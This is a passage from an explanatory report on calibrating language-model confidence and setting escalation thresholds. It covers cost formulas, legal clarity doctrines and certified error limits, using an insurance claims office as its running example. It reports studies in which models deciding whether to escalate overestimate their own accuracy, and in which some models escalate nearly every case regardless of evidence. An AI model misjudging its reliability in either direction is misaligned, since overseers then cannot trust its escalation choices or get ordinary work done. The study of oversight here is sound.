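Calibration error falls steadily down the table because confidence was high throughout and accuracy rises towards it. The models do not improve in the same way at giving right decisions higher confidence than wrong ones. Qwen3.5 9B had the best calibration but did this less well than three of the weaker models. For that model, the prompt asking for calibrated confidence reduced calibration error from 0.14 to 0.10 but lowered AUROC from 0.76 to 0.67, so the scores became less useful for picking out mistakes.

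Zheng and colleagues then tried to use stated confidence to decide which cases should go to a person. They tuned the rule on separate cases, and the best version they found left every model's decisions unchanged. Simple text searches for contradictions, missing information and danger signs worked better, and adding stated confidence to them did not consistently improve results. But the searches depended on particular phrases and found nothing in 30 paraphrases written to avoid them.

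These results are reason for caution about small models, but they don't show how a large one would perform, since the biggest model tested had 9.7 billion parameters. A single author decided which actions were correct, and no clinician checked those decisions. The moderation studies at Reddit and Zefr also suggest that results on written policies depend heavily on how an organisation obtains the confidence score.

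### What newer models have changed

Newer models appear to be less sensitive to wording. Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider collected new human answers to a set of insurance stories and tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, with and without "reasoning" (working through a problem before answering). Purushothama and colleagues report that with reasoning, the model was relatively robust to rewording but still did not match human judgments well. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, draw the same conclusion about current commercial models in general, which can still give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question. They suggest asking a model for arguments on both sides and letting the judge evaluate them.

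More reasoning does not always produce better readings. *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* reports that GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a legal classification task. Performance fell as reasoning effort increased, because the reasoning models were too critical of ambiguous terms. Even GPT-4.1 scored only 0.60 out of 1 on F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

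A model can also give stable answers out of habit rather than from a careful reading. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested models as appeal judges. The newer models almost always upheld the lower court's decision when precedent required it, but their answers varied more when precedent required them to overturn it. Real courts reject most appeals, and the researchers suggest that models may have learned to do the same by default. A claims system trained on an insurer's past decisions could similarly learn to pay for child seats and refuse navigation devices by default, and its confidence would look steady until an unusual claim arrived.

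Recent models can agree on a wrong answer, as Arbel and Hoffman found in an experiment with hidden contract terms. Their six models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. One contract required a tea company to buy bottles from a manufacturer, and a hidden clause let the manufacturer charge for unwanted stock. In 84 runs, the models correctly worked out that the tea company had to pay. When asked what price the manufacturer could charge, however, they got it wrong in every run, and 81 runs gave the same wrong answer, the price listed elsewhere in the contract. People did much better on this question. A confidence score based on agreement between runs would have been 81 ÷ 84 = 0.96 for that wrong answer, even though the runs came from several companies' models.

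Arbel and Hoffman also tested a simple rewording. They asked three models about disputes under 145 recently filed contracts, once whether one party should win and once, in a separate session, whether the other should. The verdicts were consistent about 85% of the time, which is far more consistent than most models in the insurance test, but the rest depended on which party the question named.

These studies of newer models all measured accuracy or consistency, and none tested whether readings given 0.9 confidence on disputed rules are correct about 90% of the time. Saka's study of Claude Opus 4.8 on human rights cases comes closer, but it looked at whether a court had found a violation, not how an ambiguous phrase applied to a set of facts. The calibration of the strongest 2026 models on ambiguous rules is largely untested, so an office cannot assume it is as bad as GPT-4's or good enough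 to rely on.

The claims office can test its own system for each fault. Its reliability table already measures overconfidence. To test for instability, the office could rerun 100 of the panel's claims with the answer options in reverse order and count how many scores cross the 0.80 threshold. If 12 do, the order of the options determined whether the system acted or escalated in 12% of the sample. To test for insensitivity to disagreement, it could compare the average score on claims that divided the panel with the average on unanimous ones. If the two averages are the same, the office cannot use the score to identify claims its own experts would disagree about, even if the score is well calibrated overall.

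## Setting the escalation threshold from costs

Judges had to decide how clear a statute must be to count as clear long before confidence scores existed, and many American legal doctrines depend on the answer. A court applies the text if it is clear, but if it is ambiguous, the court may consult records of the legislative debates or choose a reading that avoids a constitutional problem. The claims office makes a similar distinction when it acts on high-scoring readings and sends the rest to an adjuster.

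### Where judges set the bar

Kavanaugh (2018), in *The Role of the Judiciary in Maintaining the Separation of Powers*, estimated that he called a text clear if it favoured one reading by about 60 to 40 or 65 to 35, while a few colleagues seemed to require 90 to 10. No precedent establishes which threshold is right. If the adjusters' 7 to 3 split measured the clarity of Steve's clause, Kavanaugh would call it clear and those colleagues would call it ambiguous.

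That difference can decide a case. Kavanaugh (2017), in *Two Challenges for the Judge as Umpire*, imagined three judges reviewing a government agency's rule under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. One judge thinks the statute is clear and the agency has misread it. The other two also think the agency's reading is not the best one, but they find the statute ambiguous, so they defer. The agency wins two to one, although none of the judges thinks its reading is the best one.

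Kavanaugh's remedy was for judges to look for the best reading instead. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) adopted this approach for agency cases in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, abandoning *Chevron* and holding that every statute has "a single, best meaning", even if some judges consider it ambiguous. But *Overruling Chevron Without a Coherent Theory of Statutory Interpretation* (2024) points out that ambiguity still triggers most of the Court's other interpretive doctrines. Re, in *Clarity Doctrines*, says courts have not settled whether the bar for clarity should be the same in every case.

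Doerfler (2018), in *High-Stakes Interpretation*, argues that the bar should rise with the stakes, and borrows two stories from the philosopher Keith DeRose. In the first, a couple plan to deposit their pay on a Friday, but they see long queues as they drive past the bank. One of them says he knows the bank will be open tomorrow, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago, and suggests driving home. In the second, they have just written a large cheque that will bounce unless they deposit the money before Monday. He has the same evidence but now admits he doesn't know, and goes in to make sure.

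Doerfler concludes that people need stronger evidence to act on a belief when more depends on it, so courts can reasonably be slower to call a text clear when the stakes are high. *Bond v. United States* shows the limits of this principle. Prosecutors used a chemical weapons statute against a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a former friend's car door, mailbox and door knob. The Supreme Court found the statute ambiguous, partly because applying it to a local crime would have had serious constitutional consequences. Doerfler accepts that the stakes mattered but thinks the Court did too little to explain away the statute's precise definitions.

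High stakes justify caution only when there is a safe option. The couple have one, because they can join the queue. In another of Doerfler's examples, a bomb squad has time to secure only one of two buildings. Choosing the wrong building would be equally bad either way, and the squad cannot wait for better evidence, so it should go to the building where a bomb is more likely. An office should therefore compare the cost of a mistake with the cost of avoiding it.

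In a later article, *How Clear is "Clear"?*, Doerfler answers the complaint that judges have no common standard by arguing that a text is clear if it is clear enough for the purpose at hand, and purposes differ. Doerfler also thinks a biased judge could exaggerate "more likely than not" as easily as "clear". The claims office can guard against such exaggeration better than a court, by writing down its costs in advance and checking its scores against results. It should also keep costs out of the scores. If a claim involves more money, the threshold should rise but the score should stay the same, because the clause and the evidence have not changed.

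### A threshold from two prices

Suppose that an adjuster's review costs the office $30 and a wrong decision costs $150 on average, counting losses to both the office and the policyholder. Assume for now that adjusters never make mistakes. Let p be the probability that a reading is correct, r the cost of a review and e the cost of a wrong decision. If the office acts on the reading, its expected cost is (1 − p)e. If it escalates the claim, it pays r. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

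(1 − p)e > r, or p < 1 − r/e

The threshold is 1 − 30/150 = 0.80, the figure the office has been using. If Steve's score of 0.72 were well calibrated, acting on it would cost an expected 0.28 × $150 = $42, so a $30 review would be worth paying for.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a wrong decision cost $300, the threshold would be 0.90. If it cost $60, the threshold would be 0.50. The office would then almost never escalate a yes-or-no question, because the likelier answer always has a probability of at least 0.50.

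DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold gives the lowest expected cost when scores are perfectly calibrated. They also show that overconfidence lets through readings that should be escalated. If every score is too high by 0.10, a threshold of 0.80 lets through readings whose chance of being correct is as low as 0.70. The office had this problem with its middle group, which scored 0.85 but was right 75% of the time.

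The table shows the formula's results for the 1,000 claims that the examiners' panel decided. The last column shows the results if adjusters decide 10% of claims wrongly instead of none.

| Policy | Claims reviewed | Total cost, perfect adjusters | Total cost, adjusters wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every reading | 0 | $32,250 | $32,250 |
| Review every claim | 1,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 |
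| Review scores below 0.80, uncorrected | 200 | $24,750 | $27,750 |
| Review scores below 0.80, corrected | 500 | $22,500 | $30,000 |

If adjusters make no mistakes, using the corrected scores is the cheapest option. The office acts on 500 readings, 50 of them wrong, which costs $7,500, and spends $15,000 on reviewing the rest. Correcting the scores saves $2,250, all of it from reviewing the 300 claims in the middle group instead of acting on them. Acting on one of those claims costs $37.50 on average, while reviewing it costs $30.

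A high review cost can make escalation hardly worthwhile. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error. That gives a threshold of only 0.36, so a check is worth its cost only if the reading is more likely wrong than right. They chose their own threshold by trying values from 0.35 to 0.70 on past cases, and the value with the lowest cost was consistently near 0.5. The double counting in their cost formula would by itself raise the ideal threshold to 0.68.

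### When reviewers make mistakes

If adjusters are wrong 10% of the time, escalating a claim costs $30 for the review plus 0.10 × $150 = $15 for the errors that remain. The office should pay that $45 only if acting on the reading would cost more, which happens when p is below 0.70. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, gives the general rule, where q is the reviewer's accuracy:

threshold = q − r/e

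A review is worth its cost only if the reviewer's accuracy exceeds the system's by more than r/e, which is 20 percentage points here. The adjusters' accuracy of 0.90 is only 15 points above the middle group's 0.75, so the office should now automate that group. It should still review the lowest group, where the system is right 55% of the time. With the lower threshold and corrected scores, the total cost is $27,750. The old threshold with uncorrected scores gives the same total, but only because the two mistakes cancel out.

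Steve's claim shows why the office still needs the correction. His uncorrected score of 0.72 would clear the new threshold of 0.70, but Platt scaling, with the values fitted earlier, lowers it to about 0.61, so the claim goes to an adjuster.

Shaikh's formula assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate on every case. That may be fair in Shaikh's setting, where a small language model hands difficult work to a stronger one, but claims that are hard for the system may also be hard for people. Suppose the adjusters are right on only 70% of the lowest-scoring group. The expected cost of a review is then $30 + 0.30 × $150 = $75, more than the $67.50 expected cost of acting on the system's reading. The office therefore needs to know how accurate its adjusters are at each score level, and whether they remain as accurate when they can see the system's answer and may follow it.

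Sometimes it is best to gather more evidence before deciding whether to escalate. Shaikh's small model can do this by working longer on an answer before handing over. The office can also phone for a missing fact. In the claim where nobody recorded the navigation device's location, a call would move the probability of "covered" from 0.44 to either 0.72 or 0.02, which can change the decision.

Assume perfect adjusters again, and a call that costs $5. Without it, the office escalates and pays $30. With it, there is a 60% chance that the office still escalates, and a 40% chance that it can refuse the claim with only a 2% risk of error:

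$5 + 0.6 × $30 + 0.4 × 0.02 × $150 = $24.20

The call saves $5.80 on average.

### Whose losses count

The single figure of $150 hides a difference between two kinds of error. Suppose that wrongly paying a claim costs $100 and wrongly refusing one costs $400, and that five out of every six errors are wrong payments. The average is still $150, but with perfect adjusters the office now needs two thresholds:

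- **For "covered":** 1 − 30/100 = 0.70
- **For "not covered":** 1 − 30/400 = 0.925

Even the office's most accurate group of readings is right only 90% of the time, so the system could approve claims by itself but not refuse them.

The policyholder bears most of the cost of a wrong refusal. Perhaps only $40 of the $400 falls on the office, because few people complain. If the office counted only its own losses, the threshold for refusals would fall to 1 − 30/40 = 0.25, and adjusters would go from reviewing every refusal to reviewing none. The office's real incentive to review is even weaker, because it also keeps the money it should have paid.

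Published cost figures may have the same omission. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an error from the business a company would lose when customers left because of undetected mistakes. That excludes harm to people who were never customers, such as someone injured after reading a post encouraging self-harm. The method would work even less well for a benefits office, whose claimants cannot switch to another provider. If wrongly refusing a disability benefit costs a household $6,000, a $30 review is worthwhile unless the reading is at least 99.5% likely to be correct. Few systems could show they meet that standard, which is a reason to look for thresholds with guaranteed error limits.

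Doerfler also criticises courts for readily finding plain meaning in criminal statutes, as though little were at stake, while becoming cautious when a reading might invalidate an act of Congress. A defendant facing prison would probably consider the criminal case more serious. Doerfler argues that if the courts' attitude is unjustified, they should use the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, much more often.

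### Limited time and repeated questions

The formula assumes that the office can buy as many reviews as it wants at $30 each. With perfect adjusters and the original $150 error cost, it gives 500 reviews. If the adjusters have time for only 300, they should take the claims on which a review saves the most. A review saves $37.50 on average in the lowest group ($67.50 − $30) and $7.50 in the middle group, so the adjusters should review all 200 claims in the lowest group and 100 from the middle group. The total cost is $24,000, which is $1,500 more than if they could do all 500 reviews.

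Reviewers should not always start with the case that has the lowest confidence score. A $2,000 mistake with a 10% chance of happening has an expected cost of $200, while a $150 mistake with a 45% chance has an expected cost of $67.50. Priority also depends on review time. If one review takes an hour and another takes half an hour, the longer one has to save at least twice as much to take priority. Bachar and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed costs do not reflect differences in severity or in reviewers' expertise, and suggest treating escalation as a problem of allocating limited resources.

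The formula also leaves out the value of an answer for deciding later claims. Suppose 30 of the claims escalated each month depend on whether portable devices are car accessories. Deciding them one by one costs $900 a month. If senior examiners spent $1,500 on a careful ruling that settled the question, the office would recover the money in less than two months. It might therefore be worth escalating the first such claim even if its score were above the threshold.

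Bachar and colleagues apply this idea in their design by using unclear definitions to prompt policy changes, but their cost formula leaves out the benefit. If the examiners get the question wrong, however, the office will repeat their error in all 30 claims every month, so the ruling deserves more care than an ordinary review.

### When experts split evenly

A reviewer may add the least accuracy when a rule is most ambiguous, which is also when escalation seems most natural. If experienced adjusters divide five to five on a claim, half of them will disagree with whatever the office decides. An adjuster chosen at random is no more likely than the system to agree with another adjuster, so under the formula the office should not spend the $30 on review.

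Even in Steve's case, with a 7 to 3 split, escalation looks wasteful by this standard. 70% of the adjusters agree with the system's answer, "covered", while two adjusters chosen at random agree with each other only 53% of the time. Sending the claim to one adjuster gives Steve a 30% chance of an answer that most of the others reject. Asking all ten would avoid that, but it would cost $300 to prevent a $150 mistake.

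A rule for resolving doubt may be better than another opinion. Doerfler uses the term *decision rules* for rules that a court applies when it has considered the evidence and still does not know what a text means. They make sense if one kind of mistake is safer than the other. *Contra proferentem*, which favours the party that did not draft an unclear contract, can serve as a decision rule in insurance. If a later ruling on a claim is equally likely to go either way, paying the claim has an expected cost of 0.5 × $100 = $50, while refusing it has an expected cost of $200. Sending it to an adjuster who is equally likely to pay or refuse has an expected error cost of $125, plus $30 for the review. Paying every such claim is cheaper and treats people with identical claims alike.

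One reply draws on the Supreme Court's view in *Loper Bright*. If a text has a best reading even when experts disagree, a careful reviewer might find it, and counting votes would miss the reviewer's contribution. This is most plausible when the adjusters have overlooked something, such as a definition elsewhere in the policy, and less plausible when all ten have read the same words and weighed the same arguments.

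A reviewer may still be worth the cost because a person can explain the decision to Steve, listen to his objections and take responsibility for the result. Some people will think that nobody should lose a benefit without such a hearing, even if it doesn't make the decision more accurate. The prices in the formula have no bearing on that claim, which is about legitimacy. An office that escalates for this reason should ask its adjusters for written reasons, since a bare "covered" or "not covered" would provide almost none of what it is paying for.

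### Letting a language model decide when to escalate

An office could leave the threshold to the language model by asking it whether to act on its answer or pass the case to a person. DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make that choice. Their four main tasks used records of human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate more highly. None of the tasks involved applying a written rule, though the Wikipedia task resembles content moderation.

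In most tests the model also received an accuracy signal, a sentence describing a simple statistical pattern and how often it held. One such sentence said that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model made its prediction, saw it again, and chose whether to implement it or escalate. By comparing escalation rates at different levels of accuracy, the researchers estimated each model's *implicit threshold*, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time:

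| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

A threshold can exceed 100% because the researchers fitted a straight line to the escalation rates and extended it. According to the line, a model with such a threshold would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. The line is only a rough summary, since several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models had not been told what errors and reviews cost. But an office with a threshold of 0.80 would get far too little escalation from GPT-5-mini and far too much from Llama 3.3 70B. Caution also did not vary consistently with model size,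 as the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

DiSorbo and Ju then removed the accuracy signal to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated 30% of cases both without the signal and when told that the accuracy was 85%, they took 85% as its self-estimate. The self-estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. Because this method infers confidence from behaviour, anything else that makes a model escalate less without a signal would also look like overconfidence.

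Average self-estimates could also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on Wikipedia comments. Confidence also did not predict how often a model escalated. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average self-estimate but still escalated most cases.

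A fifth task asked the models to predict whom people would want a self-driving car to save in an unavoidable accident. With the accuracy signal, the six models tested escalated between 68% and 98% of these dilemmas. DiSorbo and Ju interpret this as appropriate uncertainty about questions with no objectively correct answer. Most of the six also escalated heavily on ordinary tasks, so their results are weak evidence that they treat moral questions differently. Qwen3.5-9B's results are better evidence, because it was right on 61% of the dilemmas, above its usual threshold of 56%, but still escalated 68% of them.

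Telling a model the costs helped, especially when it could reason before deciding. The researchers told two models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which makes the correct threshold 75%. They then measured how often each model made the choice that the formula recommends:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
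| Costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Giving Qwen the costs without reasoning barely changed its choices. Reasoning without the costs made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so its choices were no better overall. Even with both, the two models made the wrong choice in about 21% and 13% of cases.

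Further training appeared to solve the problem. DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and escalate if the result was above 1. For Steve's uncorrected score, with errors five times as costly as reviews, the result would be 5 × 0.28 = 1.4, so the model should escalate. After training on three of the main tasks, the model made the right choice in almost every test, including all those on the film task, which it had not been trained on.

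The result depended on the accuracy signal. When the researchers removed it on the hotel and loan tasks, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. The share of correct choices fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when errors cost four times as much as reviews. A bad estimate does less harm at extreme cost ratios. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold is 98%, so any estimate between 75% and 85% leads to escalation.

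The training therefore taught the model a calculation that a spreadsheet can do, but not how to estimate its own chance of being right. The claims office can already estimate that chance with its scoring model and table of results. It can compare the corrected score with the threshold outside the language model, where a manager can see both numbers and change the costs without retraining anything. An office that prefers to let the language model decide whether to escalate should measure the model's implicit threshold on the office's own claims, and again whenever the supplier changes the model.

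## Setting a threshold with a guaranteed error limit

The cost-based threshold requires a price for a wrong decision, which some offices cannot give. A benefits office, for example, may have no defensible figure for leaving a disabled person without income. It can still set an error limit, such as at most 5% of the decisions it automates, and look for a threshold that will keep the error rate within that limit on future cases.

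### From labelled cases to an upper bound

A good record on a few past cases is weak evidence of a low error rate. If an office checks 20 readings and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be 10%, because at that rate about 12% of such samples would contain no errors.

The office should therefore work out how high the true error rate could be before its result became unlikely. If the true rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen readings contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 5%:

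- 58 readings: 0.95⁵⁸ = 0.051
- 59 readings: 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

Certifying a 5% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 59 error-free readings. A single error among the 59 raises the upper bound from 4.95% to 7.8%, and the office would then need 93 readings in total, with no further errors. Certifying the stricter 0.5% limit that seemed right for a disability benefit takes 598 labeled readings without an error.

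When the sample of n readings contains k errors, the upper bound is the error rate p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors is exactly 5%. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound, and a spreadsheet can compute it as BETA.INV(0.95, k + 1, n − k). In the claims office, the panel found 50 errors among the 500 readings with the highest score. The bound is 12.5%, so the office can certify a 15% limit for these readings but not a 10% limit, even though the observed rate is 10%.

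### Testing thresholds from strict to lenient

The office wants the most lenient threshold that passes. It starts with the strictest, computes the bound for all the readings at or above it, and moves down until the bound exceeds the limit. These are the results for the panel's 1,000 claims, using the original scores:

| Threshold | Readings automated | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
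|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 50 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 0.85 | 800 | 125 | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| 0.65 | 1,000 | 215 | 21.5% | 23.7% |

With a 15% error limit, the office stops after the first row and automates half its claims. With a 20% limit it can automate 80% of them, and with a 10% limit it can't automate any.

Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing a threshold whose true error rate is above the limit, and an office that ran many tests and picked the best result would be wrong more often than that. Testing in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure avoids this problem. Suppose 0.85 is the first such threshold in the sequence. The office can certify a bad threshold only if 0.85 passes, and the chance of this is at most 5% however many thresholds follow. *Learn then Test* (2021) proves that this procedure, called *fixed sequence testing*, works for any order chosen in advance,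 although some orders certify more thresholds than others.

The strictest thresholds may have so few readings above them that they fail even with no errors, which would end the test at once. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) considers only thresholds with at least 20 cases above them. For a 5% limit, the office could require at least 59 readings above each threshold, as long as it counts them before looking at which are wrong.

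The alternative is to test every candidate threshold and divide the permitted 5% chance of failure among them. With 20 candidates, each test may fail only 0.25% of the time, so a 5% error limit needs 117 error-free readings instead of 59. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) sets two thresholds at once. Its model first checks an answer from memory, searches the web if it is unsure, and flags the case for a person if it is still unsure. A claims office could do the same with a phone call to the policyholder as the middle step. The paper's proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but its main procedure picks the best of many pairs, so only the variant that corrects for this search has a full guarantee.

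### Guaranteed agreement with people

The best-known use of this method with language models is by Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*. Their models compared two texts, such as two summaries of the same post, and chose the one that people would prefer. The guarantee has two parts:

P(the model agrees with people | its confidence is at least λ) ≥ 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ

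Here λ is the threshold and α is the error limit. The second probability, δ, is the risk that an unlucky set of labelled cases leads to a bad threshold. When several people labelled a case, "people" means the majority of them.

This procedure works with any confidence score, but a better one lets the model decide more cases. Jung and colleagues developed a score called *simulated annotators*. They showed the model a few choices by one real annotator and asked it to predict that person's verdict on a new case. They repeated this for other annotators, usually five people in all, and averaged the probabilities. For Steve's claim, the office could show the model five past decisions by each of five adjusters. If the five probabilities of "covered" were 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30, the score would be 0.68.

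On comparisons of chatbot answers, this method cut GPT-4-turbo's calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. With random choices in place of the annotators' choices in the examples, the calibration error still fell to 0.11 and the AUROC still rose to 0.71, so most of the gain did not come from imitating particular people. It seems to have come from varying the prompt and averaging the results. On summaries, the annotators' real choices mattered more for ranking.

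Jung and colleagues then arranged three models in a cascade. Every case goes first to the cheapest, Mistral-7B. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to GPT-3.5-turbo, and if that model's confidence is also below its threshold, to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo also falls below its threshold, no model decides the case. They set each model's threshold using only the labelled cases that the earlier models had passed on, and gave each model a third of the permitted failure risk δ. The cascade's overall error rate is a weighted average of the three models' rates, so it cannot exceed the limit if none of them does.

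They tested the cascade on summaries with 500 labelled cases, a target of 90% agreement and δ = 10%, and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, confidence of 0.9 taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold fitted to the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
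| Cascade with an upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third row shows the result when an office picks the threshold at which past errors were just within the limit. This method misses the target about half the time. Using the upper bound made the result dependable and reduced coverage by only two points.

These models are now old, so the coverage and cost figures are mainly of historical interest, but the procedure works with any model. The cost depended on how many annotators the model simulated. On chatbot comparisons with an 85% target, the cascade with one simulated annotator cost 66% as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every case. With five, it cost 285% as much, and coverage rose only from 60.9% to 63.2%.

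People also disagreed more about the cases that no model decided. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each of 600 comparisons between chatbot answers. On average, 82% of people chose the majority answer in the undecided cases, compared with 90% in the rest. This pattern would suit an office that wants contested claims to reach a person, though choosing between chatbot answers is different from interpreting rules.

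*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* criticizes the method for assuming that errors become rarer as confidence rises, which may be false. Kotte proves that testing in a fixed order does not need this assumption. If a group of readings with middling confidence has an unusually high error rate, the test stops there and the office loses coverage, but the error limit still holds.

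### Guarantees that hold only on average

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) aims for higher coverage with a weaker guarantee. The model compares two responses in both orders and averages the probabilities to get a confidence score. If it gave "covered" a probability of 0.85 when that option came first and 0.45 when it came second, the average would be 0.65, so a preference for the first option would no longer look like confidence. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this score had an AUROC of 0.78 on one benchmark, compared with 0.60 for simulated annotators, and needed two runs instead of five.

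SCOPE then picks the most lenient threshold at which

errors ≤ α × (readings automated) − 1

This condition is much easier to satisfy than the Clopper–Pearson bound. A 5% limit needs only 20 error-free readings instead of 59, and the claims office's 50 errors in 500 would pass an 11% limit. The condition is meant to guarantee that the error rate stays within the limit on average over all the sets of labelled cases an office might have drawn. An office draws only one set, and the threshold it gets from that set may have a higher error rate than the average.

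Even that guarantee does not hold in general. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample to the same rule in the earlier method that SCOPE took it from. With 25 labelled cases and a 20% limit, the average error rate was 20.8%. SCOPE's proof treats a new case as interchangeable with the labelled ones, even though the threshold was chosen to suit only the latter. The excess may be tiny in large samples. With 1,000 labelled cases and a 10% limit, SCOPE's average error rate in its main tests was between 9.7% and 9.9%.

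Wang and colleagues repaired the rule by starting from a threshold certified on separate data and limiting how far the rule can move it. But in 51 of 60 comparisons, the repaired method automated fewer cases than *Learn then Test* methods, which also give a stronger guarantee. The claims office has little reason to use anything more complicated than the strict-to-lenient test.

### A valid guarantee with almost no coverage

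Suppose the claims office replaced its scores with random numbers. About 21.5% of readings above any threshold would be wrong, because the scores would be unrelated to correctness. With a 10% limit, the test would almost always reject every threshold. The guarantee would still hold, because the office would rarely certify a bad threshold, but whenever the test rejected every threshold, adjusters would have to decide all the claims.

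A good score can do better, but only up to a point. Kotte gives the smallest share of cases that an office must escalate when its system's overall error rate μ is above the limit α:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

For the claims office and a 5% limit, this is (0.215 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 17.4%. The office could achieve it only if all 174 escalated readings were wrong, leaving 41 errors among the other 826. Real confidence scores are far worse at ranking correct readings above wrong ones. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, SCOPE's score had an AUROC of about 0.6 with two small models. At a 10% limit, one model could decide only 2% of cases and the other 11%.

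*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) shows that the confidence small models state in words is weak evidence that their answers are right. Shen tested 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Every model's typical stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00, even for models that were right only a quarter of the time.

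Shen proves two limits on correcting such scores. First, any correction that keeps the scores in the same order, such as Platt scaling, leaves the available combinations of coverage and error rate unchanged. Second, temperature scaling cannot move a score from above 0.5 to below it. If a model's scores are always above 0.5 and it is right 22.4% of the time, as one model was on the harder questions, temperature scaling must leave its calibration error above 27.6 percentage points. The measured error was 28.3 points, and Platt scaling, which can shift all the scores down, reduced it to 6.

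With 200 labelled questions per set, Shen could certify a 20% limit for only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set, and a 10% limit for none. This was partly because there were too few labels. The best model was wrong about 8% of the time, but to pass a 10% limit, a model could make at most 12 errors in 200 (6%), even without a correction for searching many thresholds.

High coverage does not prove that a score is good either. Shen's best model could decide 99.8% of the easier questions within the 20% limit, mostly because it rarely made mistakes. The claims office could automate everything under a 25% limit, even with random scores. A buyer should therefore ask for the limit, the coverage and the error rate without escalation, because a supplier could promise "at most 5% errors" for a system that decides almost nothing.

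### What the limit does not cover

The guarantee only covers how often the system agrees with the labels the office chose, which here are the panel's decisions. If the panel habitually reads "accessories" too narrowly, a system that copies the mistake will still meet the limit. The limit also counts wrong refusals and wrong payments equally. An office that worries more about wrong refusals should test them separately against a stricter limit.

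The limit applies to the automated claims as a whole, so the error rate for one type of claim can exceed it. With a 20% limit, the office automates the middle group, which includes claims for both child seats and navigation devices. Policyholders claiming for navigation devices then face a 40% error rate, even though the guarantee holds.

The office could instead test the two kinds of claim in the middle group separately, if it chose the kinds before looking at the errors. To be 95% confident in both results together, it would test each at 97.5% confidence. The 150 child-seat claims, with 15 errors, have an upper bound of about 16% on their error rate and pass. The navigation-device claims fail and go to adjusters. A rare clause with only 20 labelled disputes could not pass a 5% limit even with no errors.

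The guarantee also assumes that future cases will have the same mix as the labelled ones. If child seats fell to a tenth of the middle group, the error rate across the 800 automated claims would rise from 15.6% to 20.1%, above the office's 20% limit.

Thresholds held up much better when the chatbots giving the answers changed than when the kind of question changed. When Jung and colleagues set thresholds using answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another, the cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs. When Shen reused thresholds from the easier questions on the harder ones, all five models tested exceeded the 20% error limit by 1 to 31 percentage points. Kotte moved thresholds between datasets on which the models' overall error rate was above the limit, and 14 of 16 transfers exceeded it. Adjusting the threshold as results came in did not fix this.

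Kotte also tested a monitor that keeps checking the evidence and allows automation only while the error limit holds. It correctly blocked all 16 transfers, but it needs the right answer for every case, including those the system did not decide. A claims office has such answers for automated claims only if its examiners keep deciding a random sample of them. When a clause is amended, the office needs to test again with new labels.

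## How seeing or not seeing the AI's answer changes a reviewer's decision

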